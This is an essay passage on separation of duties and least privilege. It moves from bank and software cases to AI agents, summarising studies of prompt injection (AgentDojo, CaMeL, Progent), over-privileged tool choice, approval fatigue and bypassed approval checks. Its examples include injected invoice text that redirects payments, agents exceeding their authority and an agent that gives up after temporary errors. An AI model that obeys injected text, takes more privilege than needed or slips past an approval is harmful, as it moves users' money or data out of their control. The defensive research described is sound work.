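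Nobody colluded. The mistake could also pass review without carelessness, because a checker who found PRINCIPAL set correctly had confirmed what he believed the rule required.

A second and third approver help less when all three tend to make the same mistakes. If three people each miss one error in ten, independently of one another, one error in a thousand gets past all of them. But if the whole team has learned the same wrong rule, every payment that depends on it will go wrong, and a fourth approver from the same team probably won't help.

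Someone who knew only that $7.8 million should leave the bank might have caught the error without understanding Flexcube's fields, if they had seen that $902 million was about to go out. According to BTW Media, an online outlet, the final warning on the screen gave neither the total nor the fact that principal would leave the bank.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults also applies here. If Flexcube had kept money in the bank unless someone released it, an employee who forgot a field would have delayed a payment, and a lender would have complained. But Cadwalader explains that the vast majority of Citibank's wires were payments to third parties, so the safer default would have added a step to nearly all of them. Citibank could have required that step only for payments above a certain size.

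The bank found the error within a day but couldn't simply take the money back. *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (Dickinson Law, 2022) reports that the trial court ruled in favour of lenders who had kept it, and that an appeals court didn't reverse that decision until 8 September 2022. It also reports that five mistaken wires of this kind, each for hundreds of millions of dollars, had become public since 2014. This suggests such errors recur, but we don't know how many wrong payments similar procedures stopped in those years.

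### How OpenSSH limits what an intruder gains

No one can test how Barings would have fared in 1995 with an independent back office, but an engineer can take an old software flaw and work out what an attacker could have done with it under a different design. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) did this for OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection.

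The part of OpenSSH that accepts logins needs the powers of the superuser, the Unix account that can do almost anything, because it has to check passwords and start a session as whoever logs in. In older versions, the process with these powers also read whatever strangers sent over the network. A single programming error in the code that read those messages could give an attacker control of the whole machine. Provos and colleagues split the work between two processes:

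1. When a connection arrives, OpenSSH starts a monitor, which keeps the superuser's powers. The monitor starts a second process, which gives up all its privileges and confines itself to an empty directory where it can't create files.
2. The unprivileged process handles all the network traffic. When it needs something that requires privilege, it sends a request to the monitor. For example, the server has to prove its identity by signing some data with a secret key. The monitor signs the data and returns the signature, but never hands over the key.
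3. The monitor accepts requests only in a set order. At first it allows two kinds, both for setting up encryption. After that it will only look up a user name, and then it will check a password. If a request comes out of turn, the monitor shuts down.
4. Once the monitor has verified the password, the unprivileged process passes on the state of the connection and exits. The monitor starts a new process that has the privileges of the user who logged in, and no others.
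5. The new process must still ask for a few things. If it needs a terminal, the monitor opens one and passes it the open file, just as the shell does for `cat`.

The monitor resembles a checker. It checks the password itself instead of relying on the unprivileged process, and it accepts only the requests that are valid at each stage. An intruder who controls the unprivileged process can't persuade the monitor to make an exception, though she can look for a programming error in how it reads requests. Provos and colleagues therefore kept the number of valid requests small and advised auditing the code that reads them with particular care.

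Provos and colleagues discussed five past flaws that had let attackers become superuser, and found that the new design would have contained all five. Three of the flaws required no login. The other two let ordinary users gain the superuser's powers, but under the new design those users would have gained no additional privileges. Some of the flaws were discovered only after the new design was built, which makes them a fairer test because nobody could have tailored the design to them.

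Five flaws are too few to estimate a rate. Provos and colleagues also counted lines of code and found that 68% of them now ran without special privilege. If errors are spread evenly, about two thirds of future flaws would fall in the unprivileged part. A design that contains 68% of flaws would still contain all five by chance about one time in seven (0.68⁵ ≈ 0.145), so this result doesn't show that the true share is higher than 68%.

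An intruder confined to the empty directory can still open network connections from that machine, which matters if other machines trust its address. She can also try to exhaust the machine's memory or processing time.

To separate privileges in OpenSSH, Provos and colleagues changed only about 2% of the existing code and added about 3,000 lines. The average login time with compression rose only from 0.775 seconds to 0.777. OpenSSH's developers have since made the separation mandatory.

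### Web pages in a sandbox

Browsers have a similar problem because they have to process pages written by strangers while running with the user's permission to read and change her files. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (2008), Barth, Jackson and Reis describe how they and their colleagues divided Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is built. At the time, most browsers ran as a single process.

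A rendering engine interprets the page, runs its scripts, decodes its images and turns the result into a picture. It runs in a sandbox, where the operating system blocks almost every attempt to open a file. The browser kernel runs outside the sandbox and handles files, the network, saved passwords and the screen. The kernel downloads a site's small icon but sends it to the rendering engine for decoding, because image decoders have a history of flaws. The rendering engine sends back plain pixels for the kernel to display.

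Sometimes a website needs a file, for instance when a user attaches a photo to an email. The kernel then opens a window where she picks the file, and it lets that rendering engine upload only what she picked. Her choice grants the permission, so the browser doesn't need to ask her to confirm. A rendering engine that an attacker has taken over can't upload her tax return just by naming it.

To test the design, Barth and colleagues took every security flaw that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had fixed between July 2007 and July 2008. For each one, they worked out which part of Chromium would have contained it:

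| | Rendering engine | Browser kernel | Couldn't classify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 87 | 33 | 9 | 129 |
| Flaws that let an attacker run any code | 38 | 11 | 5 | 54 |

They concluded that the sandbox would have mitigated 38 of the 54 most serious flaws, or 70%. Those 38 were only 29% of all the flaws. Many of the others let an attacker do things the sandbox isn't meant to prevent, such as finding out which page the user had visited before.

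More sandboxing wouldn't have helped much with the 11 serious flaws in the kernel. In eight of them, the browser passed badly checked input to the operating system in a request that some part of the browser had to make. This resembles the confused deputy problem, because the program needed the permission but used it unsafely.

After building the sandbox, Barth and colleagues also found a flaw in Chromium itself. A library for reading structured documents let a malicious page fetch the contents of other addresses. The kernel blocked the page's requests for files on the user's computer but fetched other websites for it, because ordinary pages make such requests all the time to load images.

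The second result followed from the design. The kernel treated the rendering engine as representing the whole web, so an attacker who took it over could read the user's cookies and saved passwords for every site. In 2008 the sandbox protected the files on a user's hard drive much better than her online bank account. Plug-ins, such as the one that played Flash videos, ran outside the sandbox by default with all the user's permissions.

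Barth and colleagues acknowledged on the Chromium blog that the number of flaws isn't an ideal measure of security. Browser makers counted flaws differently, and a single Firefox entry often covered 20 or 30 bugs. Attackers also adapt once a sandbox contains most flaws in page rendering, because the remaining ways out become more valuable and more people look for them. The design may therefore stop less than 70% of serious attacks, even if it would have contained 70% of past flaws.

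### Bernstein's case against minimizing privilege

Daniel Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, thought much of this effort was misdirected. In 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail, and ten years later he said nobody had found one. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong". He argued that minimizing privilege may reduce the damage from some security holes but almost never fixes them.

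His example is a small program that the Netscape browser used to look up the network addresses of websites. Researchers had confined the program so that it couldn't read the disk. But an attacker who exploited a bug in it could change the addresses it gave Netscape and redirect the user to a fake site, so the bug still needed fixing.

Bernstein proposed reducing the amount of trusted code instead. He defined code as untrusted if it can't violate the user's security requirements even when an attacker controls it completely. His example was a program that extracts the sender's address from an email. If the program can read only that one message and output only one address, an attacker who takes it over gains nothing, because whoever wrote the message could already choose the address. Bugs in the program then don't create a security hole.

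The two approaches differ in much the same way as permission and authority. Netscape's helper had lost its permission to read the disk but kept its authority over where the browser went. Bernstein's objection is therefore strong against least privilege that only shortens lists of permissions, but weaker against a version that also limits what a program can do through other programs. He recommended something close to the second version himself.

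OpenSSH comes fairly close to his standard. Each unprivileged process serves one connection, so an intruder who takes it over before login controls little besides her own connection and the network access and resource use already mentioned. Chromium's rendering engine in 2008 met the standard for users' files but not for their passwords. An engineer could apply his definition by asking, for each part of a system, what an attacker who controlled it could still do that the user forbids. The answer would be more informative than the number of permissions removed.

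Others have defended limiting damage. In *Qmail retrospective*, bajamircea (2025) agrees that the bug still needs fixing but points out that crashing an online shop is much less serious than stealing its customers' names, addresses and card details. The blogger acolyer (2018), in a review with the same title as Bernstein's paper, accepts his argument overall but also doubts his claim that least privilege brings no progress.

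The reply about damage is persuasive. If a shop expects one successful attack every ten years at a cost of $1 million, its average loss is $100,000 a year. Fixing half the holes might reduce that to $50,000. Preventing the web server from accessing the customer database might reduce the cost of each attack to $100,000, and the average loss to $10,000 a year, without fixing any holes. Smaller losses don't count as progress by Bernstein's standard, because he was aiming for software with no holes, but a shop that must use today's software has good reason to value them.

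Qmail's own history gives the reply some support. In 2020 researchers at the security company Qualys showed that a flaw catalogued in 2005 was exploitable in a standard installation. According to Help Net Security's *Vulnerability in Qmail mail transport agent allows RCE* (2020), an attacker could run commands as any user except the superuser and a few system accounts. That was serious, but superuser access would have been worse. Qualys (2020) reported that Bernstein blamed the operating system's startup scripts, not qmail. Even if he was right, software often runs in conditions its author didn't intend, and the machine's owner would still have benefited from a limit on what the intruder could do.

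### Counting permissions instead of losses

Fraud reports and flaw counts cover only cases where something went wrong. To find out how often separation of duties works, someone also has to count the firms that had no fraud. For example, if fraud occurs at 50 of 1,000 firms that separate payment duties and at 40 of 200 firms that don't, the rates are 5% and 20%. An examiner who looks only at the 90 firms that had a fraud would find that 56% of them separate duties, and might wrongly conclude that separation is useless.

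Audits can supply some of the missing numbers, because auditors check access whether or not anyone has misused it. The Texas and College Station reviews of staff access both found conflicts of duties this way. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of US public companies must also assess their financial controls every year and disclose any material weakness, meaning a gap that could plausibly let a serious error into the accounts. The disclosures include companies where nobody has stolen anything. But companies that look harder find more weaknesses, so a high count may reflect thorough auditing as much as poor controls. Measuring how much a conflict of duties costs would also require following the same companies over time and comparing their losses.

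Software can measure least privilege more directly by logging each use of a permission. On rented cloud computers, an administrator can compare the permissions each account holds with those it has used. If a backup program holds 200 permissions and has used 12 in three months, the other 188, or 94%, are candidates for removal.

The 188 unused permissions behind that percentage may include one that the program needs to restore the firm's data after a fire. The calculation also gives the same weight to a permission to list file names as to a permission to delete the customer database. A company that sells software for trimming permissions has an interest in quoting a high figure, so an independent count that weights permissions by the harm they could do would be more useful. The 12 permissions in use may not all be necessary either, because some of the log entries could come from an intruder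 who has taken over the backup program.

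## Tests of permission limits on AI agents

A backup program with 200 permissions uses them only as its programmers specified, unless an intruder takes it over. An AI agent decides which permissions to use while running, and the text it reads can change that decision. Suppose a treasurer gives a payment agent her login and asks it to pay the invoices in her inbox. Anyone who can email her can then try to influence how the agent uses her permissions.

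*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem. For example, an invoice might contain a line saying that the supplier's bank details have changed, and the agent might then pay the new account. The bank's software makes the payment because the login is valid. Whoever wrote the line has no permission to move the firm's money, but moves it through an agent that has permission, much as the Tymshare user overwrote the billing records through the compiler.

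Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to a language model. The compiler received the name of the output file separately, so the user could send a capability instead of the name. A language model receives the treasurer's request and the supplier's invoice as one run of text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, point out that models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. There is therefore no fixed place to attach the treasurer's permission. Developers can train a model to ignore injected instructions, and they can also limit the damage when it follows them.

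### Five places to limit an agent

Surapani and colleagues argue that software should authorize each tool call separately instead of trusting an agent once it has logged in. The decision would take account of whose authority the agent is using, the operation, its target and arguments, the task the user delegated, and where the information behind the call came from. A login check covers very little of this. For the payment agent, the firm could set limits in five places:

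| What the firm limits | Example | What an injected line might still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The tools the agent sees | It has no tool for sending email | A payment to the wrong account |
| The calls it can make | It can pay only when a receiving report is on file | A payment to the wrong account for goods that did arrive |
| The arguments of a call | It can pay only accounts on the supplier list, up to $12,000 | An early or inflated payment to a real supplier |
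| The data that comes back | It gets the supplier number and amount, but not the PDF | A false amount |
| What it can delegate | A helper agent can read invoices but not pay them | A false report from the helper |

A limit on each call doesn't limit the combined effect of many calls. An agent that may pay up to $1,000 at a time can still pay $20,000 in twenty payments. Surapani and colleagues list bounds on these combined effects among the main unsolved problems.

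### How AgentDojo measures attacks

Comparing such limits requires tasks, attacks and a way to score both. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and an online bank. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, and the attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to his account.

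The benchmark places the attacker's text in data that the agent has to read to do its task. Ordinary code then compares the simulated accounts before and after the task to check whether the agent paid the bill and whether the attacker received any money. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection might mislead the judge too.

The study reports three figures for each agent: how many tasks it completes when nobody attacks, how many it completes correctly during an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. None of the ten models tested completed more than 66% of the tasks, even without an attack. More capable models were often easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions either.

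The wording of an attack greatly affected its success rate. The most effective message told the agent that it had to do another task first, and addressed both the model and the user by name. It succeeded in 47.7% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-4o. A version that used neither name succeeded in 45.8%, but one that used the wrong name for the user succeeded in only 23.2%. The models tested were from 2024, so the figures are more useful for comparing defences on the same model than for estimating the risk from a current one.

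Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a simple form of least privilege. Before reading any outside data, the model chose the tools it needed for the task, and the software removed the rest. An agent that had to summarize emails could then read them but not send any. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%.

A tool list can't stop an attack that needs the same tools as the task, and 17% of the cases were of this kind. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill needs the payment tool, which can also send money to a thief. The method also fails when the agent has to read something before it can know which tools it needs.

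### Separating the planner from the reader

One response is to keep the model that chooses the actions away from untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a planning agent could send work to isolated agents that return only symbolic results. CaMeL, a 2025 design that Debenedetti helped develop, uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted data, and tracks where each value came from. A design of this kind could handle a request to pay today's filter invoice if it is under $12,000 as follows:

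1. The planning model receives the treasurer's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the supplier number and amount, looks up the supplier's account, checks the amount and pays.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. At the extraction step, it gives the PDF to the reading model, which has no tools and can return only a supplier number and an amount.
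3. The software labels every value with its source. The amount came from the PDF, while the account number came from the firm's supplier list.
4. Before paying, the software checks the labels against the firm's rules. One rule might require the account number to come from the supplier list.

An instruction in the PDF to forward the inbox has no effect, because the planner never reads it and the program has no step for sending email. A line giving new bank details also fails, because the program takes the account from the supplier list. Unlike the tool filter, this design blocks the attack even though the task and the attack both need the payment tool.

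The reading model can still return a false amount, and the program will pay it if it is under the limit. An attacker can cause this without changing the plan. Debenedetti and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asks for a hotel recommendation and an injection in one hotel's listing makes the model choose that hotel.

The planner also has to know the steps in advance. If the treasurer asks the agent to do whatever the warehouse manager's email requests, the planner can't write those steps without knowing what the email contains. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), who developed the competing design *Progent*, object that CaMeL requires changes inside the agent and affects how well it completes its tasks.

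### Checking every call against changing rules

Progent puts a policy gate between an agent and its tools without changing the agent. The policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. For example, a rule might allow payments of up to $12,000 to supplier 301. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it. The gate blocks any call that no rule covers, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires.

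A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the May 2026 version, Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email titled "TODOs for the week":

1. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy model proposes adding tools to read email, look up the user's Slack name and post a message. These are new permissions, so they need approval.
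3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is alice. The policy model proposes limiting posts to that name. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to send the email, but no rule allows it. The gate blocks the call and returns an error message.
5. The agent posts the summary and finishes the task.

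The injection might also fool the policy model into proposing a rule that allows the email, so a separate program compares each proposed policy with the current one. This program is a solver, which determines whether a set of logical conditions has a solution. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*). Suppose the current policy allows payments of up to $12,000 to supplier 301. Lowering the limit to $5,000 is a narrowing. Lowering it to $5,000 but allowing any supplier is an expansion, because it permits a $100 payment to supplier 302 that the current policy blocks.

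Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink. The guarantee doesn't depend on a language model recognizing an attack.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o to run the agent and to write the rules. They let the agent use harmless read-only tools throughout.

| Arrangement | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy with no updates | 2.5% |
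| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

The agent reportedly completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it, whether or not it was under attack. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

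The 1.0% result is good evidence that a model can write useful rules. It doesn't test the solver, because Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion, whatever the solver's verdict. The result with human review is also limited, because they assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any change that added a malicious recipient.

The improvement was smaller in absolute terms for models that already resisted attacks. Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%. Shi and colleagues also used Progent to protect a group of seven agents, a coordinator and six specialists, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. They applied a single policy to the whole group because all seven agents worked for the same user, so the experiment tested limits on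 the group as a whole but not the division of duties within it.

### Whether agents choose the weaker tool

A policy gate limits what an agent can do, but the agent may still choose a permitted tool that is more powerful than it needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and government. Each scenario provides six tools that can all do the job, three with low privilege and three with high privilege. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. It can use the normal personnel form or bypass the usual checks by writing directly to the employee database.

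The low-privilege tools at first return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues counted how often it used a high-privilege tool before it had tried every low-privilege tool.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, but under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors had a large effect even on models with low rates. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

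Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably stop it from using more privilege than a task needed, such as using an administrator's tool to change one field. Yang and colleagues applied an existing safety-training method to two models. On a separate test of harmful behaviour, the first model's score fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, and the second's fell from 41.9% to 6.7%. But the first model's rate of unnecessary high-privilege use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the second's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

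#### Showing agents the privilege of each tool

Perhaps the agents couldn't tell which tools were more powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added a privilege note to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models and compared these notes with an instruction to follow least privilege, with the notes and instruction combined, and with an unrelated note about response times.

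Most models used high-privilege tools too early less often when they had the privilege notes. The response-time notes didn't help any model. The largest fall was for Qwen3.5-397B:

| Information given to the model | High-privilege tool used too early | High-privilege tool used at any time | Task completed without a high-privilege tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
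| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Least-privilege instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Notes and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The notes halved early use of high-privilege tools, but reduced use at any time only from 77.2% to 73.0%. With the notes, the model often tried all three low-privilege tools once, got an error from each, and then used a high-privilege one. Yang and colleagues don't count this as early use, although a second attempt with any of the low-privilege tools would have succeeded. The instruction to retry before using more privilege did more than the notes to keep the model from using high-privilege tools at all.

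Caution can also leave the work undone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a high-privilege tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks when given no added information. It usually tried each low-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32.0%. Stopping may be right if the alternative is overwriting a database, but the errors were temporary, and an employee would probably have tried again a minute later.

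Parkinson and colleagues ran each condition once, with the tools in a single order. Their rates for some models were close to those in the original study, but Llama-3.1-8B used high-privilege tools too early in 12.9% of scenarios, compared with 55.9% in the original. How a laboratory runs a model may therefore matter as much as the information it gives the model.

### Training agents to use less privilege

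Yang and colleagues also tried training models to avoid unnecessary use of high-privilege tools. They showed models examples of good choices, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score. The score was highest when the model completed a task with low-privilege tools and lowest when it used a high-privilege tool too early. Training reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary high-privilege use from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The training scenarios were new but followed the same design as the test.

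Tu and Tu (2026) used more varied tasks in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*. Their agent, built on the small model Qwen3.5-4B, ran commands and called services in a sandbox. For each task, they defined how much authority was sufficient in six respects, including writing data, running code, reading secrets and making lasting changes. For example, if the task was to read a bug report and suggest a fix, the agent could read the file, but changing it counted as excess authority.

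Tu and Tu trained the model on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others, repeating each several times for a total of 2,896 attempts. An attempt was a safe success if the agent completed the task with sufficient evidence, left everything in the correct state and didn't exceed its authority. The safe success rate was 64.36% without the training and 98.48% with it, although the least-privilege instruction was the same in both cases.

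Most of this improvement came from completing more tasks. Tu and Tu's figures imply the following counts:

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks | 1,996 | 2,875 | +879 |
| Completed tasks with excess authority | 132 | 23 | −109 |
| Safe successes | 1,864 | 2,852 | +988 |

About 89% of the additional safe successes (879 of 988) came from tasks the agent had previously failed to complete. Excess authority fell from 4.56% of attempts to 0.79%, a much smaller change than a reader would expect from the headline figure.

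The headline figure also comes from the best of three training runs. On a 206-task subset of the full 500-task test, the three runs reached 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3%, compared with 61.7% before training. Tu and Tu used this subset to choose the best run.

The training transferred poorly to ToolPrivBench. Under the standard prompt, the trained model used high-privilege tools too early in 45.0% of scenarios, compared with 45.2% before training. Learning not to read secret files apparently didn't teach the model to retry a failed connection. After Tu and Tu continued training with 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench, the rate fell to 38.1%, or 26.7% when the prompt included a least-privilege instruction. They recommend using training alongside permission gates and sandboxes, not as a replacement.

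### Refusals, approvals and vague requests

Every limit that blocks attacks can also block legitimate work. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence that used a separate model to look for injections and stopped the agent whenever the model found one. This defence raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. Progent can reject every expansion automatically, which gave the best security of its fully automatic settings. In the example with the to-do email, however, this would have prevented the agent from reading the messages it had to summarize.

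The alternative is to ask a person. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of policy updates needed approval, and concluded that the burden on users is low. But if a firm's agents make 500 updates a day, a clerk has to judge 30 requests a day. If one request in 200 is malicious, she will see one about once a week. If she approves everything, she will be right 99.5% of the time and stop no attacks. People who face many such requests may start approving them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

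Tu and Tu cite a finding by Anthropic that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, accepted about 93% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users had stopped paying attention, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to mix requests known to be harmful with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users rejected.

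Anthropic responded by having models make many of these decisions. According to Tu and Tu, its system missed 17% of 52 selected actions in which an agent had exceeded its task. Outside testers found a miss rate as high as 81% under their conditions, and 36.8% of the actions they examined never went through the check. For instance, an agent that needs approval to run a command may be able to get the same result without it by editing a file. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation applies to an AI approver as it does to a password check.

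An approver, whether a person or a program, may also be asked to approve an open-ended job, such as finding out why filters have become more expensive. Nobody can list in advance the permissions that such a job needs. Tu and Tu describe two studies of this difficulty. In AuthBench, leading models had to work out a task's permissions in advance, and they left out some access that the task needed and granted some that it didn't. In FORTIS, ten leading models exceeded the necessary privilege more often when the request was incomplete or its wording emphasized convenience.

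In Shi and colleagues' example, the to-do list and the injected instruction both reach the agent by email, and both call for tools that the original policy didn't allow. The agent should follow the to-do list because the user asked it to carry out the tasks in that email. A rule could accept new tasks only from that email, but it would fail if an attacker had taken over the sender's account, and it would block a legitimate correction that arrived in a second email.

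### What fixed tests leave out

AgentDojo gives an agent one task at a time and then clears its context, the text it has available when it chooses its next action. A payment agent at work might handle hundreds of requests without clearing its context. Debenedetti and colleagues note that an injection could tell the agent to wait until a later task provided the tools the attacker needed. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks, plans that change along the way, and both helpful and malicious instructions from third parties. The helpful instructions make the test harder because an agent that ignores everything outside the user's request will fail some tasks.

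A fixed set of attacks also doesn't include what an attacker would try after learning how the defence works. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks aimed at Progent's policy updates, including one that told the policy model to allow the tools the attack needed. These raised the attack success rate only slightly, which is encouraging, but an attacker who stands to gain $12,000 may try many more than three.

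An attacker who can try repeatedly may also succeed despite a low success rate per attempt. If each malicious invoice independently had a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 100 would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attempts may not be independent, since the 1% is an average over many different cases. That average could come from a few attacks that work nearly every time, and an attacker who found one could repeat it.

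ToolPrivBench never penalizes an agent for refusing to use a powerful tool, because its low-privilege tools are always sufficient. In a real firm, restoring the supplier list after a disk failure may require an administrator's tool, and an agent that neither uses it nor asks for it hasn't done its job. Parkinson and colleagues also point out that real tools fail and recover in more complicated ways than simulated ones.

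Some attacks require no extra permission. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks in which injected text persuades an agent to choose a different but legitimate hotel. They reasoned that someone who controls a hotel's listing can put false information in it, which would mislead a person just as easily. The exclusion is fair in a test of permissions, but the firm can still lose money this way, just as it can when a real supplier bills for filters that never arrived.

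## Tests of separated proposal, approval and execution

In the tests of Progent, a call ran as soon as it passed the policy gate. Other actions often have a gap between approval and execution, so a payment can change after the treasurer has approved it, or go out twice on one approval. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system to address this gap for AI agents that run commands and change files, and tested it on 313 cases. The paper is a single-author preprint, and all its experiments ran on one Windows computer.

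### Four roles

Jing puts four roles between the agent and the operating system:

- The **planner** drafts an action.
- The **policy gate** allows the action, refuses it, or asks a person to approve it. If nobody answers in time, the gate refuses.
- The **executor** runs only approved actions, and checks the approval again before it does.
- The **auditor** reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

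The planner can submit an action as a text command or as a form with fixed fields, such as the type of operation and the file's full path. The form is easier to check because the gate doesn't have to work out what a command will do when it runs. The agent can't write to the gate, its rules or the log.

The gate is fixed code with a file of 17 rules and contains no language model. It always gives the same answer to the same action under the same rules, and a persuasive message has no effect on it. The experiment therefore tests the separation of an AI agent from ordinary software, not from a second agent. Jing also left collusion between agents out of scope.

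### Approving the exact bytes, once

Suppose an agent writes a script that deletes old temporary files, and the gate approves it. The agent then edits the script to delete the ledger. If the approval refers to the script's name or a description of the task, the executor will run the new version. Jing's first implementation had this flaw.

In the corrected version, the gate calculates a digest of the script, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single byte. The executor recalculates the digest just before running the script and refuses to run it if the digests differ. In a test with real files, two of seven alterations deleted a decoy file before the correction, and none did afterwards.

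Each approval also works only once, so an agent cannot use one approval to pay the same $12,000 repeatedly. An earlier version blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and the single-use rule raised this to 100%.

Commercial products have had similar flaws. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, covering flaws that have all since been fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, for instance because the screen had shown the user only part of the command. In the other five, an approval remained valid after a change that should have cancelled it. The advisories show that these flaws occur in practice, but not how often.

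Checking the conditions for approval separately can also let through an action that no valid approval covers. Suppose one manager approves version 7 of an order. The buyer then changes the order to version 8, and a second manager approves that version but later withdraws the approval. A program could check whether any approval is still in force, then whether anyone has approved the current version. Both checks would pass, although no approval in force covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval to meet every condition at the moment the action takes effect.

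A single-use approval may not prevent a duplicate payment if the agent can get another approval too easily. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who confirms one $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds, but the bank's reply is lost. The agent asks again, the system issues a new approval based on the same confirmation, and another $500 goes out. In 10,152 simulated runs with an uncertain outcome, agents repeated an equivalent request 39.8% of the time, and 58.0% of the time when the reply was lost.

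Xu and colleagues solve this by recording the user's original decision and how many transfers it allows. Every retry and every request from a helper agent counts against that allowance. The bank must also recognize a retry as the same payment. *Agenra* (2026) describes a stricter system that uses up the approval even if the action fails. This also prevents duplicates, but someone has to approve the payment again after every failed attempt.

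### Results of the 313 cases

The test had 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 dangerous operations disguised to get past a gate. Another 31 cases tampered with an action or its approval after the gate had decided, and 32 broke part of the system, for example by removing the policy file. Jing calculated attack success from 117 of the disguised operations, because the other five could never have run.

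| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Share of 117 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no gate | 115 | 98.3% |
| Simple gate that checks command text | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full architecture | 36 | 30.8% |
| Full architecture and operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that got past the full architecture. It limits which files a program can change, however the agent words its command. This is closer to least privilege than to separation of duties, because the sandbox restricts what the executor can do rather than adding another decision about whether to do it. A firm that installed only the four roles should therefore expect a result nearer 30.8% than 7.7%.

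The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox would behave. Jing also reran the relevant attacks in the real sandbox. Of the 66 attacks that could test it, 5 (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is misleading, because the model had not predicted that any of those five would succeed. A better test compared the same attacks with and without the real sandbox. In 45 of 88 pairs, the attack succeeded without the sandbox and failed with it, and the reverse never happened.

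The 7.7% also leaves out the openly dangerous operations. Jing reports that the final configuration wrongly allowed 23.0% of dangerous actions, which matches 17 of those 74 operations. That rate counts every request for human approval as granted, on the assumption that the agent might approve its own requests. It would have been lower if a person had refused some of them.

The system's security controls blocked 6 of the 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox refused them because its list of permitted folders was shorter than the gate's. Making the two lists match might allow some of these tasks, but it could also let an attacker reach more.

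Comparing the bytes before execution raised the number of tampering cases the system blocked from 19 to 28 of 31 (61.3% to 90.3%). It made no difference to the disguised attacks, which change nothing after approval.

### Telling a model to ask first

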